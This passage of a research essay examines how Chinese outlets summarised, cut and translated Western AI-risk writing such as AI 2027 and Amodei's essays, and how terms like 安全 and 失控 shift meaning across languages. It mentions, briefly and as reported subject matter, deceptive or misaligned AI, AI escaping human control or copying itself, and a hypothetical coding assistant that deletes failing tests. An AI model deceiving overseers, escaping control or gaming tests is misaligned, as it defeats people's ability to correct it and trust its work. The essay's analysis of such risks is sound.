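Only 43% of the articles mentioned competition between the United States and China, almost always in passing. The share was 60% for *AI 2027* and 18% for Amodei's essay. With a little over twenty articles on each, that is roughly a dozen against four, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The figures also imply that about half of the articles on the other two essays mentioned the competition, so the share for Amodei's essay was unusually low.

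There are two plausible reasons. Rivalry drives the plot of *AI 2027* but takes up only part of one section of Amodei's essay, so a summariser short of space can leave it out and the rest still makes sense. Amodei also names the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as the most likely builder of an AI dictatorship, which is much riskier to print than a story about a fictional Chinese company that comes second. The percentages can't distinguish between these reasons.

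The earlier study agrees quite well with the later one. As jeanne_ and eeeee describe their nine items, five discuss the rivalry, at least briefly, and a sixth mentions it only as a joke.

Neither study has a comparison group, and a reader of the first one asked for the same analysis of Western coverage. Another reader unintentionally provided a small comparison by posting a column they had written about *AI 2027* for Business Weekly, a magazine in Taiwan, where mainland rules don't apply. The column covers Kokotajlo's forecasting record, deceptive AI and safety budgets, but it omits DeepCent and the theft and mentions China only as the target of American chip limits. One column proves little, but it suggests that short summaries leave out the Chinese half of the story for ordinary reasons as well as political ones.

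### AI Era's timeline

*AI 2027* came out on 3 April 2025, and AI Era published an article about it on WeChat less than a day later. Sina Finance, a large financial site, carried the article next, followed by The Paper (澎湃新闻), a state-owned news site that is livelier than the traditional party press. The original has two endings, but AI Era included only one in its headline, announcing that the doomsday timeline had arrived and that superintelligence would take over the world in 2027, leaving people as "NPCs", the background characters in a video game.

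The article included charts from the original, photographs of two of its authors, and an eight-entry timeline that jeanne_ and eeeee translated word for word. The timeline begins in late 2025 with the world's most expensive AI. Programming becomes automated in early 2026, and AI replaces some jobs late that year. In 2027 there is an algorithmic breakthrough in March, AI that improves itself in June, AGI in July, and a system better than human AI researchers in September. By December another system is consolidating power, and people have a few months left to control their future.

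All of that comes from the original, but AI Era removed every event involving China. In the original's mid-2026 entry, China wakes up to the importance of AGI. AI Era's version skips from early 2026 to late 2026. Liu Pangpang, a blogger on Tencent News, kept the entry in his own timeline and asked whether China hadn't already woken up ahead of schedule. AI Era also cut DeepCent and the theft of the American model.

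Leaving out the other country changes the argument about alignment as well as the politics. In the original, the developers see signs that their AI is misaligned but keep going because the other country might overtake them. Without that rivalry, a Chinese reader learns that machines will soon escape human control but has little idea why anybody would keep building them. The obvious remedy in the original, some kind of agreement between the two governments, also makes no sense when the story has only one country.

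AI Era ended its article with critics who considered the scenario unscientific or unrealistic, including the American computer scientist Ali Farhadi. It also cited Kokotajlo's earlier estimate of a 70% chance that AI would destroy humanity as an example of the team's extreme views. This gave readers who reached the end fair warning that the forecast was disputed, but the article did not tell them about the cuts.

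The headline also gave the length of *AI 2027* as 76 pages, but the document has 71. Several other Chinese items repeated the figure, including a post that appeared on a small site called Yumiok two days later. Writers are unlikely to make the same odd mistake independently, so some of them probably took the number from AI Era or from a source that AI Era had also used.

These writers may have borrowed only the page count. Many of their items link to the English original, and a blogger can read the whole scenario in English and still take the page count from another report. The number may also come from a version of the PDF with different page breaks.

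But copying affects how to read the larger study. If several of Duff's 61 sources are based on one AI Era article, they repeat one editor's decision to stay neutral and leave China out. The percentages are a fairly good measure of what readers saw, but a poorer measure of how many editors independently made the same choice.

### Who publishes the summaries

AI Era and Synced are media companies with millions of followers each on WeChat, and mainstream sites regularly reprint their articles. Their articles are free, so they need a large audience to attract advertisers and sponsors, which helps explain how quickly they publish and the headlines they choose. Duff nonetheless counted AI-focused accounts such as these among the best sources in his collection, and judged AI Era's summary of Amodei's essay faithful and earnest, if breathless.

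Reprinting also gives a technology outlet a commercial reason to cut politically awkward passages. Sina Finance and The Paper can reprint an article about runaway machines unchanged, but their editors would have to do more work on one about Chinese spies and a coup against the Party, or take more of a risk in running it. No one needs to tell AI Era to make these cuts, because an outlet that makes them in advance will have more of its articles reprinted.

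Financial media are another large group. Duff found extensive coverage of all four essays on Sina Finance, the investors' site Xueqiu, the newspaper 21st Century Business Herald and Wall Street News. Their readers have practical reasons to care whether superintelligence is close. Wall Street News, for example, introduced Amodei's essay with the rush of capital into AI computing, his forecast of 10–20% annual economic growth and the threat to half of entry-level office jobs. It presented the danger of losing control of AI alongside these economic forecasts.

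State-affiliated bodies played a small part in the coverage Duff found. The Paper carried *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay, and a state-backed think tank discussed *Superintelligence Strategy*. A headhunting firm was among the translators.

### Threads, clips and a complete translation

On Zhihu, unlike in a news article, nobody edits the answers into one account. On 4 April 2025 a user asked what people thought of the former OpenAI researcher's predictions. The thread drew at least 36 answers and 155,480 views, and Zhihu placed it among its trending posts within three days.

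The respondents disagreed with the forecast and with one another. Hu Yiming accepted that AI might progress quickly but questioned the forecast's assumptions about how hard alignment would be, and linked the scenario to a consensus in OpenAI's circles in favour of a Manhattan Project. Two others dismissed it as semi-science fiction, possibly written to influence American policy. Arima Kana took it more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had done well.

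Much of the thread was about China. Many users objected to the country's role as the villain, and one asked why former OpenAI staff hated China when, by this user's figure, 28% of OpenAI consisted of Chinese immigrants. A few wanted Beijing to be tougher on the United States or to "reunite with Taiwan". Despite AI Era's cuts, Chinese readers could therefore find the US-China rivalry discussed on another popular site the same week. That introduction wasn't neutral either, because the people discussing the rivalry were annoyed about it.

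jeanne_ and eeeee infer that the Zhihu users had read the original in English, partly because so few people had opened the Chinese translation and partly because the users referred to other Western writers on AI. Some clearly had. But a user could also have picked up the outline from AI Era and known about Geoffrey Hinton already, so the thread says little about how many people read the scenario itself.

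On Bilibili, a user called 7okis translated and summarised most of *AI 2027* in a video walkthrough that had 105 views. The video included most of the early scenes in China but skipped some protests against the Chinese government in the happier ending. 7okis told viewers to look up the other ending for themselves, and compared *AI 2027* with stories by Philip K. Dick and with *Universal Paperclips*, a game about a machine that turns everything into paperclips.

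A second Bilibili account posted a 46-minute clip, with Chinese subtitles, from the roughly three-hour interview that Kokotajlo and Alexander had given to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The clip contains the first four sections, which cover the scenario, the forecasts for 2025 and 2026, why language models weren't making discoveries, and whether an intelligence explosion is likely. It leaves out the later sections on the race with China, nationalisation and misalignment, and jeanne_ and eeeee checked that the account hadn't posted them separately.

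They treat this as a sign that the uploader preferred to avoid questions of control and power. That is possible, but someone who simply subtitled the first quarter of the long interview would have produced the same clip. The clip also leaves out a section on whether superintelligence could transform science, which nobody would need to censor. The case for deliberate avoidance would be much stronger if the uploader had removed the part on China and kept the sections on either side.

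The study also found one complete Chinese translation of *AI 2027*, which its publisher attributed to Google's Gemini 2.5. It too had 105 views, while the Zhihu thread had almost 1,500 times as many. By 2025 a machine could translate a long English report, but this made almost no difference to what people read. Those who wanted the full text could open the English site, perhaps with a translation tool in their browser, and everyone else seems to have wanted a summary or an argument.

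Another faithful version drew even less attention, with 24 views after two weeks. A blogger posted it on Juejin, a site for programmers, under the title "AI 2027: A Science Fiction Article". It was brief but included the race, the theft and Taiwan.

### What Wall Street News left out of Amodei's essay

On 29 January 2026, Wallstreetcn, a large outlet that calls itself Wall Street News in English, published *Human civilization faces the most severe test!* (2026), which contained its own summary of Amodei's essay followed by what it called a full translation. Duff reported only one cut, the paragraph on the CCP, but an English version of the Chinese article suggests there were more.

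The differences are clearest in the third section of Amodei's original essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he discusses how states and companies might use AI to seize power.

| In Amodei's third section | In the translation |
|---|---|
| AI could lead to a global totalitarian dictatorship | Missing |
| AI surveillance is one of four tools for autocrats | Missing, so three tools remain |
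| People already worry about TikTok as CCP propaganda | Missing, though the rest of the passage on propaganda remains |
| The CCP comes first among four possible abusers of AI | Missing, so democracies come first |
| The US should not sell chips, chip-making tools or data centres to the CCP | Missing, though the statement that chips are the main bottleneck remains |
| China is several years behind in producing advanced chips | Kept |
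| Autonomous weapons could be vital for defending Taiwan | Kept |
| Democracy may be the only viable form of government in the age of AI | Kept |

The fourth row matters most. Amodei lists the possible abusers in order of severity, with the CCP first and democracies that are competitive in AI second. The translation drops the first item but keeps the introduction to the list, so Amodei appears to consider democratic governments the most serious threat, which is close to the opposite of the original.

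The cuts also left inconsistencies in the text. With the surveillance passage gone, a later sentence still referred to three "aforementioned" tools, though only two came before it. Further on, Amodei discusses domestic surveillance as an item from the list, but the list no longer includes it. In the passage on chips, he condemns "this sale", though the remaining text mentions no sale before that point. A careful reader could have worked out that something was missing, but probably not what it was.

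The English version gives three different titles to one of Amodei's earlier essays, so a machine probably produced it, and its exact wording deserves little weight. A machine could also have dropped a sentence by accident. But accidental omissions would not be concentrated on one political party, and nearly all the deleted passages in this section contain "CCP" or "totalitarian" in the original.

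The translation keeps Amodei's proposal that democracies use their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within, and his comparison between selling advanced chips and selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. An official who read the whole text for its politics would surely have objected to these passages, and to the one on Taiwan. It looks more as though somebody searched for a few politically sensitive words and deleted the text around them. A Chinese language model used for the translation could have made similar cuts without anybody choosing them.

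Other publishers made lighter changes. In the headhunters' translation, "CCP" became "large state entities". A summary by the account 硅星GenAI discussed the misuse of AI to seize power but left out Amodei's explicit references to the Chinese government. Readers of either version would still learn Amodei's general point that governments might abuse AI, but not which government worried him most.

### Who does the cutting?

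Direct state orders are the least likely explanation for most of these cases. Mainland readers could apparently open the originals, and outlets made different cuts, which would probably have been more uniform under a central instruction.

It is less clear why *AI 2027* is accessible in China. jeanne_ and eeeee suggest that censors focus on material that could bring crowds together, and that a long English forecast with few Chinese readers wouldn't do that. Readers of the study offered other explanations. One pointed out that the national firewall works from a list of banned sites, and that even popular new sites can stay off it for months. Another thought the censors hadn't seen *AI 2027* yet. A third supposed that the censors could tell a prediction from a call to action and wanted their own government to be well informed.

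AI Era wrote the article about the *AI 2027* timeline and published it on WeChat before Sina Finance and The Paper carried it. The study records no differences between the three versions, so a writer or editor at AI Era most likely made the cuts. The study raises the possibility of pressure from higher up, but the two mainstream sites may just have reprinted what they received.

Individual writers clearly knew that the subject was risky. Liu Wei, whose blog is called "Let's make AGI Real", covered the theft of the American model and the Chinese AI that betrays its makers. He called China 东大, literally "East Big", a thin disguise that might get past a keyword filter. Liu used WordPress, which is hard to run from inside China, so he may live elsewhere. The Juejin blogger may have used the label "science fiction" for a similar reason, although some Zhihu users used it as an insult.

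Platforms are harder to judge because researchers can't see posts that software blocks. In the Zhihu thread, users could publicly discuss *AI 2027*, chip controls and even Taiwan, but the surviving comments on those subjects mostly defended China or demanded a harder line. Any comments that agreed with Amodei about the Party might have been blocked or deleted before researchers could count them, or people might have thought it unwise to write them.

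Motives other than fear could also produce these texts. Duff suspects that Chinese readers prefer technology to geopolitics, which might also explain why *Superintelligence Strategy*, with its focus on deterrence, did so poorly. A reader of the earlier study suggested national pride as another motive. To this reader, the scenes in which China advances by stealing made the whole report sound like another complaint about China, and would put off people who had just watched DeepSeek succeed. On this view, an editor who cut those scenes did so to keep the report's politics from hurting its argument about AI.

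All of these motives probably operate, often in the same person. The Wall Street News translation is the best evidence of caution, because it kept plenty of geopolitics but left out the Party's name. AI Era's timeline is more ambiguous. An editor writing eight lines for programmers might have dropped DeepCent anyway, but would hardly have dropped every mention of China.

jeanne_ and eeeee hoped that changes in these patterns could show how seriously Beijing takes AGI. If the leadership came to see it as a matter of national security, they expected more consistent blocking of foreign forecasts, a narrower range of acceptable views at home and official messages about China's own ambitions. The idea is reasonable, but it needs a way to tell official cuts from voluntary ones, and outsiders usually don't have one. A government might also keep its serious discussions off the internet altogether,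 as one reader noted, and leave the public argument alone.

### Low engagement or a million readers?

The two studies seem to contradict each other on audience size. jeanne_ and eeeee concluded in April 2025 that engagement was uniformly low. A year later, Duff estimated that Chinese coverage of the same scenario had probably reached more than a million readers.

Much of the difference comes from what each study could count. Only four of the nine early items have published view counts, totaling 156,453. The Zhihu thread accounts for all but 973 of these views, and the other three items were a programmer's blog post and two obscure videos. The study had no readership figures for the AI Era article, which had by far the best distribution. "Low engagement" fairly describes the typical item in this sample, but it doesn't describe the Zhihu thread and may be badly wrong about the AI Era article.

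Duff's collection covered a year more than the first study's, had more than twice as many items on *AI 2027*, and included the large accounts. The extra year made less difference on Zhihu, where all the threads on *AI 2027* had nearly 200,000 views in total by then. The original thread had reached close to four-fifths of that in its first weeks. Most of the additional audience must therefore have come from news sites and WeChat accounts, either because they kept publishing or because the first study couldn't measure them.

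In both samples, a few items had most of the readers. Most of Duff's sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. His totals are rough because WeChat's public counter stops at 100,000, and anyone adding up views has to guess how many more the most popular articles had.

View counts also overstate readership. Somebody who opens AI Era's article, sees the same text on Sina Finance and then visits the Zhihu thread adds three views. A million views could easily come from a few hundred thousand people, and fewer would have reached the critics at the end. That is still a large audience for an argument about alignment, and far larger than the complete translation's.

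Of Duff's sources on *AI 2027*, 60% mentioned the rivalry, but the share of readers who learned about the Chinese half of the story could be well below that, leaving aside people who went on to Zhihu. AI Era, with its millions of followers and its reprints, left the rivalry out, while the bloggers who described it in detail had almost no readers. Neither study weights its articles by views, so the size of the difference is unknown.

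### Coverage since spring 2026

Chinese media also report on Western events about AI risk, not only long essays. In April 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on existential risk from AI with two leading Chinese academics, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng. A prominent Chinese commentary, which several sites carried, stressed Sanders's fears and his proposal for an international treaty modelled on Cold War nuclear agreements. An editor had nothing awkward to remove, because the speaker was American, two of the guests were Chinese, and the proposal was for cooperation.

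An editor could take the Party out of *The Adolescence of Technology* and still have a long essay about AI, but taking China out of Anthropic's next major policy paper would have left almost no content. The paper, published on 14 May 2026, four days before Duff's article, set out two scenarios for AI leadership in 2028. It urged democracies to secure a commanding lead and avoid a neck-and-neck race with the CCP by using export controls and cracking down on distillation attacks, in which a company trains its model on a rival's outputs.

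Two weeks later Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry, openly attacked the paper. Liang and Hu (2026), in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, called it "inexplicably ill-timed" and complained that Anthropic had advised Washington to slow China down instead of calling for dialogue. They described the scenario in which the United States keeps a lead of 12 to 24 months and dominates the writing of AI rules. Because they wrote in English, the article is better evidence of what the newspaper wanted foreigners to hear than of what Chinese readers were told.

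In another essay on the subject, in June 2026, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips with one another, deny them to adversaries, and gradually make membership attractive to the rest of the world. The section on the coalition names China only once, in a sentence on export controls, and never mentions the CCP. Deleting politically sensitive words would therefore remove very little, and the section would still be a plan to contain China.

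By the end of August, hostile coverage was also appearing in Chinese. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a WeChat account belonging to the state broadcaster, published a long profile of Amodei and Anthropic. The profile began with his hopes that AI would cure most diseases and end poverty, and with the success of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, which it said 39% of the world's developers used. It then covered American opposition to the company and a warning from China's industry ministry that Claude Code could send users' locations and identifying details to remote servers without their consent. It asked how a company so sure that it was saving humanity had become a byword for "overreach, surveillance, and hegemony".

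In January, AI Era had described Amodei as gentle and elegant. The contrast doesn't prove that technology media changed their minds, since a state broadcaster's outlet and a commercial one have different jobs and might have disagreed in January too. But Duff had concluded in May that China had no coherent state-led account of transformative AI, and that this left room for Western ideas. Yuyuan Tantian was now giving WeChat readers an official-sounding description of Amodei, one of the main sources of those ideas. It quoted his hopes accurately and used them to make Anthropic look hypocritical.

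## Do the key terms keep their meaning in translation?

Even a complete translation can change an argument, because the nearest Chinese word may mean something slightly different to its readers. Specialists in both languages mostly recognise each other's terms for alignment and loss of control, but existential risk has several competing names in Chinese. The word 安全 (*anquan*) causes more serious trouble because it means both safety and security, and in Chinese regulation it also covers what a chatbot may say about politics.

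| English term | Usual Chinese | Literal meaning | Other renderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 安全 | Being free from danger | 安全性 ("the property of being safe") |
| Security | 安全 | The same | 安保 ("protection" or "guarding") |
| Alignment | 对齐 | Lining things up | 价值对齐 ("value alignment") |
| Superalignment | 超级对齐 | Super lining-up | The English word |
| Loss of control | 失控 | Losing control | 脱离人类控制 ("breaking away from human control") |
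| Existential risk | 生存风险 | Risk to survival | 生存危机 ("survival crisis"), 存在性风险 ("risk to existence") |

### Alignment and superalignment

对齐, used to translate "alignment", is an everyday word. Chinese word processors use it for lining up text with a margin, and office workers use it for getting colleagues to agree on a plan. Newcomers will gather that one thing has to match another, but not which things. The same is true of the English word, and a one-line definition solves the problem in both languages.

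The longer term, 价值对齐, means "value alignment". This is narrower than the usual definition of alignment, which includes plain intentions. A coding assistant that deletes failing tests has ignored what its user wanted, but few people would call that a clash of values. The term also leaves open whose values are meant. In China an obvious candidate is the official list of "core socialist values" (社会主义核心价值观), whose name contains the same word, 价值, so a general reader could take value alignment to mean obedience to that list. The Chinese writer Wang Huanchao has attacked the term itself.

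Translation into English can also shift the tone. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Jeffrey Ding translates 价值对齐失效, a risk named by a Chinese state research academy, as "value alignment lapses". Engineers use 失效 for the failure of a part, but "lapse" sounds more like a brief slip. Ding prints the Chinese beside the English, so readers who know Chinese can see the choice.

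Superalignment is a little opaque in both languages. Someone who sees 超级对齐 without an explanation may think it means ordinary alignment done very thoroughly, rather than the alignment of systems more capable than people. Chinese specialists are unlikely to make this mistake. In 2024 Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, said on a podcast of the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, that Chinese experts followed OpenAI's superalignment work daily.

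### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word 安全 (anquan) means both "safety" and "security". The fullest account of this problem is *Not All anquan Is the Same*, by the Chinese computer scientist Xingyu Zhao (2026). Zhao borrows a test from two British researchers, in which safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings and security concerns the harm its surroundings may do to the system. A self-driving car that fails to recognise a pedestrian has a safety problem, while one that a stranger can take over through the internet has a security problem.

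Zhao's best example is the British government's decision in February 2025 to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to stress national security and crime. The usual Chinese translation of both "safety" and "security" is 安全, so the institute's Chinese name stays the same. Similarly, the engineers' slogan "if it is not secure, it is not safe" becomes "if it is not 安全, it is not 安全".

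The word 安全 can mean both "safety" and "security", so a word-for-word translation can lose the distinction. "A company can improve security while neglecting safety", which might describe a laboratory that guards a deceptive model very well, becomes 公司可以加强安全而忽视安全, in which the company strengthens 安全 while neglecting 安全. A translator can restore the distinction by writing 网络安全 (cybersecurity) the first time, but that term doesn't cover locks, guards or dishonest employees.

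A translator working from Chinese to English has to choose between English terms. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) quotes China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* in both languages. The framework contains the phrase 确保技术演进安全、可靠、可控.

- **With "safe":** "Ensure that the technology develops in a safe, reliable and controllable way." This is a promise that AI won't hurt people.
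- **With "secure":** "Ensure that the technology develops in a secure, reliable and controllable way." This is a promise that attackers won't break it. It may also remind an American official of earlier Chinese demands for "secure and controllable" technology, which foreign suppliers took as a way to push them out.

The phrase alone could be translated either way, but the rest of the sentence is about threats to human survival and the need to keep AI under human control. That makes "safe" the better choice, and Tsinghua CISS uses it. A journalist who quotes only the first half of the sentence could defend either translation.

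Zhao wants Chinese engineers to keep 安全 for safety and call security 安保, a word already used for the protection of embassies and their staff. Writers would keep the official names of laws and standards, and add the English word in brackets when a term first appears. Zhao admits that existing names are the strongest obstacle, since laws, textbooks and the names of university subjects already use 安全. Zhao answers the complaint that 安保 doesn't sound like a computing term with the example of "firewall", which was once a building term.

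Until something like this catches on, translators use workarounds. Ding writes "Safety/Security", which is faithful but leaves readers to work out which one the writer meant. Official bodies sometimes emphasize different things for different audiences. China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes is called the China AI Safety and Development Association in English. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, which the Carnegie Endowment prints alongside the English one, puts development first and calls the body a research network.

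The ambiguity also affects research that counts words. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) mapped how terms connect in AI policy texts from the United States, the European Union and China. In the Chinese texts, 安全 appeared 196 times and had more connections than any other term, including "artificial intelligence". The paper's table translates it only as "safety". Some of those uses probably concern hackers or forbidden content, so the count is weak evidence of how much Chinese officials worry about what English speakers call AI safety.

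### When 安全 includes political content

In April 2025 China issued a national standard on the basic 安全 requirements for generative AI services, which took effect that November. The standard's own English title translates 安全 as "security". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) chose "safety" for its translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), because the standard is mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems, and less about deliberate attacks. The first of the 31 risks listed in the standard is incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system, which an English reader would not expect from either word.

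Alex Colville of the China Media Project argued in 2025 that this standard and others issued with it put the regime's political security first. He links them to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, where developers must file a model before releasing it to the public. Under the standard, developers should keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. One set of sample questions, partly written by a body involved in the drafting, treats human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power, and democratisation in Taiwan as a threat to national unity.

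Colville also questioned three approved Chinese chatbots. When asked in English to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation programmes, the models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work, while Alibaba's named some but added official views. Zhipu's model also replied that Taiwan had no "democratization process". Colville asked only a handful of questions, but the answers are roughly those that would score well on the sample tests.

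The full list is more mixed than Colville's examples suggest. Eight of the 31 risks are classed as violations of core socialist values, including pornography and ethnic hatred as well as separatism and harm to the national image. Another nine are kinds of discrimination. The remaining 14 include stolen trade secrets, invasion of privacy, harm to physical or mental health, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. A Western company would probably test for many of these too.

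However, the minimum numbers are highest for the first group. Developers need at least 50 test questions for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each risk in the other groups. They also need a library of filter keywords, with at least 200 for each risk under core socialist values and 100 for each kind of discrimination. A model can't refuse every awkward question, because another test bank contains at least 500 questions that it must answer, on subjects including China's political system and history.

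CSET took a similar view of a companion standard, a draft on training data that it translated as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. CSET's introduction to the translation explains that the draft's idea of safety and security includes both people's physical safety and the censorship of criticism of Communist Party rule.

The standard's 31 risks do not include loss of control or help with biological weapons. An early draft of the technical document behind the standard did mention deception by AI and biological weapons as long-term risks, so the drafters evidently knew that 安全 could include such risks.

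Other Chinese texts use the word in the same way. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* also has 安全 in its title, and it warns that AI might suddenly become much more capable, obtain outside resources, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. These risks are clearly distinct from concerns about political content.

The disagreement matters most for a pledge that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed in December 2024. Its Chinese title uses 安全, where the English version has "safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment took the pledge as evidence of a surprising consensus with Western developers on safeguards against catastrophe. Colville replied that ten of the signatories had contributed to the content standards and probably understood the pledge in the same sense.

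That is a good reason for caution but not strong evidence about the pledge. A company that needs approval for its chatbot has a reason to help write the approval rules, whatever it thinks about runaway AI. The tests the signatories run would be better evidence than the word used in the pledge they all signed.

English accounts can therefore mislead by selecting only one meaning of 安全. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told the Carnegie Council that Concordia's survey of AI safety in China covered material on risks from the most advanced models, such as misuse for weapons or escape from human control. That limit was reasonable and Ng stated it openly, but someone who read only the survey and someone who read only Colville would have quite different ideas of what the term means to Chinese officials, both based on real documents.

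Zhao's new word would not solve this problem. To the Party, a chatbot that calls for revolution harms the society around it, so under Zhao's test it is a safety matter and the word would still be 安全. An English translator who wants readers to notice this has to add a note.

### Loss of control, existential risk and the paired glossaries

The most sustained attempt to compare vocabulary comes from unofficial US-China talks on AI and national security, which the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have held since 2019. The two teams wrote parallel glossaries so that each could see what the other meant by its terms. The first pair, Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) and Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), dealt largely with weapons and military command.

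The teams next turned to terms for AI risk. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, they proposed 20 terms and each side defined nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). They took up loss of control around the end of that year. By June 2026 the talks had reached 14 rounds and each side had published three reports on terminology, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

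The glossaries did not produce common definitions, and Brookings states that its definitions are neither official nor authoritative. The glossaries are useful mainly for showing where the two sides differ.

The Chinese term for "loss of control", 失控, is an everyday word that also describes skidding cars and unruly crowds. Li Qiang, the military-law scholar who wrote Tsinghua CISS's entry on the term, found no established Chinese definition of it as applied to AI. Li proposed that an AI system is out of control if it fails to operate according to the goals people intended, or if people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. The Brookings definition, however, requires that people be unable to direct or oversee the system, for instance because it deceives them or copies itself.

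The coding assistant that deletes failing tests would meet the first part of Li's definition, even though its user can switch it off at once, but it wouldn't meet the American definition. So if a Chinese official reported a case of 失控, an American could imagine something much worse than what had happened.

Li's entry also quotes a third use of the word, to describe terrorists gaining knowledge of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. In that case people lose control of the knowledge, but the AI may be doing exactly what its user asks.

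Even this bilingual text contains translation errors. The English version gives 失控风险, the risk of losing control, as "uncontrolled risks", which sounds like risks that nobody is managing. In the passage on weapons, the Chinese warning is about what happens if the knowledge is not effectively controlled, but the English reads "Without insufficient management", which means the opposite.

Existential risk is harder to translate. Benjamin Todd, arguing against hasty translation, worried about 生存危机, which differs by one character from 生化危机, the Chinese title of the zombie game *Resident Evil*. 危机 also means "crisis", which suggests that the disaster has already begun. 生存风险 avoids both problems, but 生存 means "survival", so a reader would think of extinction and might miss that the term also covers a future in which people survive but their prospects are permanently ruined. 存在性风险 is closer to the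 English, but 存在 is also the philosophical term for "being", so a newcomer might expect something about existentialism.

The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* uses no set term and instead refers to threats to humanity's "survival and development" (生存发展). This phrase covers both halves of the concept fairly well, although "development" in Chinese official writing often means economic growth.

Key terms also vary in meaning within English. A Brookings glossary defines an existential risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of the world's population, or immediately make at least half of the world's infrastructure or liveable environment unusable, though not necessarily for good. Humanity could recover from such an event, so a Chinese expert who had learned the term from Nick Bostrom's books would apply it to far fewer disasters than the American definition covers,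 and even a perfect translation wouldn't reveal the difference.

Even a good translation of "existential risks" may sound foreign in Chinese. In a column on Tsinghua CISS's website, Dong Ting treats the term as American vocabulary that presents Silicon Valley's companies as both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Dong contrasts the term with China's slogan that AI safety is a global public good.

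The entries on weapons show why such differences might matter to diplomats. The American glossary calls a weapon autonomous if it can select and attack targets without further human action, even if an operator can override it. The Chinese glossary, from Tsinghua CISS, separates "acceptable" autonomous weapons from "unacceptable" ones, which must have five features, including that nobody can stop them once they start. A weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action but can be switched off is therefore autonomous under the American definition but not "unacceptable" under the Chinese one. Two governments could agree to ban "unacceptable autonomous weapons" and have very different weapons in mind.

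### What machine translation changes

Software translates a long document in minutes for almost nothing, but it makes all the choices described above, usually without a note to the reader. The Chinese page for the Carnegie Council's podcast, an older machine translation, mistranslates Concordia AI as 协和人工智能公司, a literal rendering of "Concordia" plus "artificial intelligence company". The organisation's Chinese name is 安远AI, so a reader who searched for the name on the page would have trouble finding the organisation.

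The Chinese version also gets one person's name and another's role wrong. Kwan Yee Ng becomes 关义伍, which keeps the English order and so makes Kwan look like the surname. The introduction describes Tse as a "policy affiliate" of a British research centre, which the Chinese translates as 政策附属机构, a term for a subsidiary organisation. Most of the conversation is still in English, including Tse's remark about superalignment.

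Current systems are much better, but they still struggle with specialist terms. *HardMTBench* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 systems on 10,000 difficult pairs of Chinese and English passages from 12 fields. An AI judge gave the legal translations an average of 92 out of 100 for quality, but only 59% of the legal terms matched the expected ones. The share of matching terms ranged from 45% in history to 66% in science and technology. The test counts good synonyms as misses, so the true error rate is lower. But synonyms can still cause confusion in a policy text, where a reader may assume that two terms for the same thing have different meanings.

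Omissions have become rarer. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper by Tencent researchers, reports accuracy problems in 56% of 5,000 real-world translations by the company's previous model, and omissions or additions in 21%. The new model, released in November 2026, cut mistranslations by 43% and omissions or additions by 74%, which leaves accuracy problems in about a third of texts and omissions or additions in one in 18. As accidental omissions become less common, a missing paragraph is better evidence that someone removed it or trained the model to remove it.

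Tencent's study also used an AI judge to score translations. When it scored the same translations between Chinese and English ten times, its scores varied far less than those of ten human annotators. But its choice of the better translation matched that of translation experts in only 60% of pairs, compared with an average of 55% for the annotators, so its error counts are probably rough.

Another way to check a translation is to translate it back. *LLM-BT-Terms* (2025) did this with 18 technical terms from the summary of a well-known paper on image recognition. Fourteen came back unchanged from simplified Chinese and 16 from traditional Chinese. One model wrote the first character of "residual learning" as 殞, "to perish", instead of the similar-looking 殘, "remaining". The method catches errors like that, but it would miss the main problem with 安全, because "safety" can be translated as 安全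 and back to "safety" even though the Chinese reader can't tell which meaning the author intended.

Chinese specialists often avoid such problems by leaving the English term in a Chinese sentence, but language models may undo this. *ChiEngMixBench* (2026) tested nine open-weight models on 1,167 pairs of sentences about AI and computer science. The sentences in each pair were identical except that one used an English term and the other its Chinese counterpart. In most pairs, the models assigned a higher probability to the all-Chinese sentence. A model that writes according to those probabilities would replace "safety" with 安全 even where an author had kept the English word to make the meaning clear.

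## What do safety organisations and expert meetings in China pass on?

Safety organisations and expert meetings pass on fewer ideas than Chinese technology media, but they word them more carefully and reach more powerful people. They rarely translate whole essays. Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation behind the 2022 lecture series on alignment, mostly brings foreign researchers to speak in China and does its own research. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are closed meetings at which Chinese and foreign scientists sign a short statement that appears in both languages. Specialists agree on the text before publication, so they at least have a chance to discuss problems such as the two meanings of 安全.

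### Concordia AI and its forums

Concordia AI (安远AI) calls itself a social enterprise, a loose term for an organisation that may earn money but exists for a social purpose. According to a 2023 statement, it takes no government money. That leaves donations and fees for advice as sources of income, but the statement doesn't name the donors or clients.

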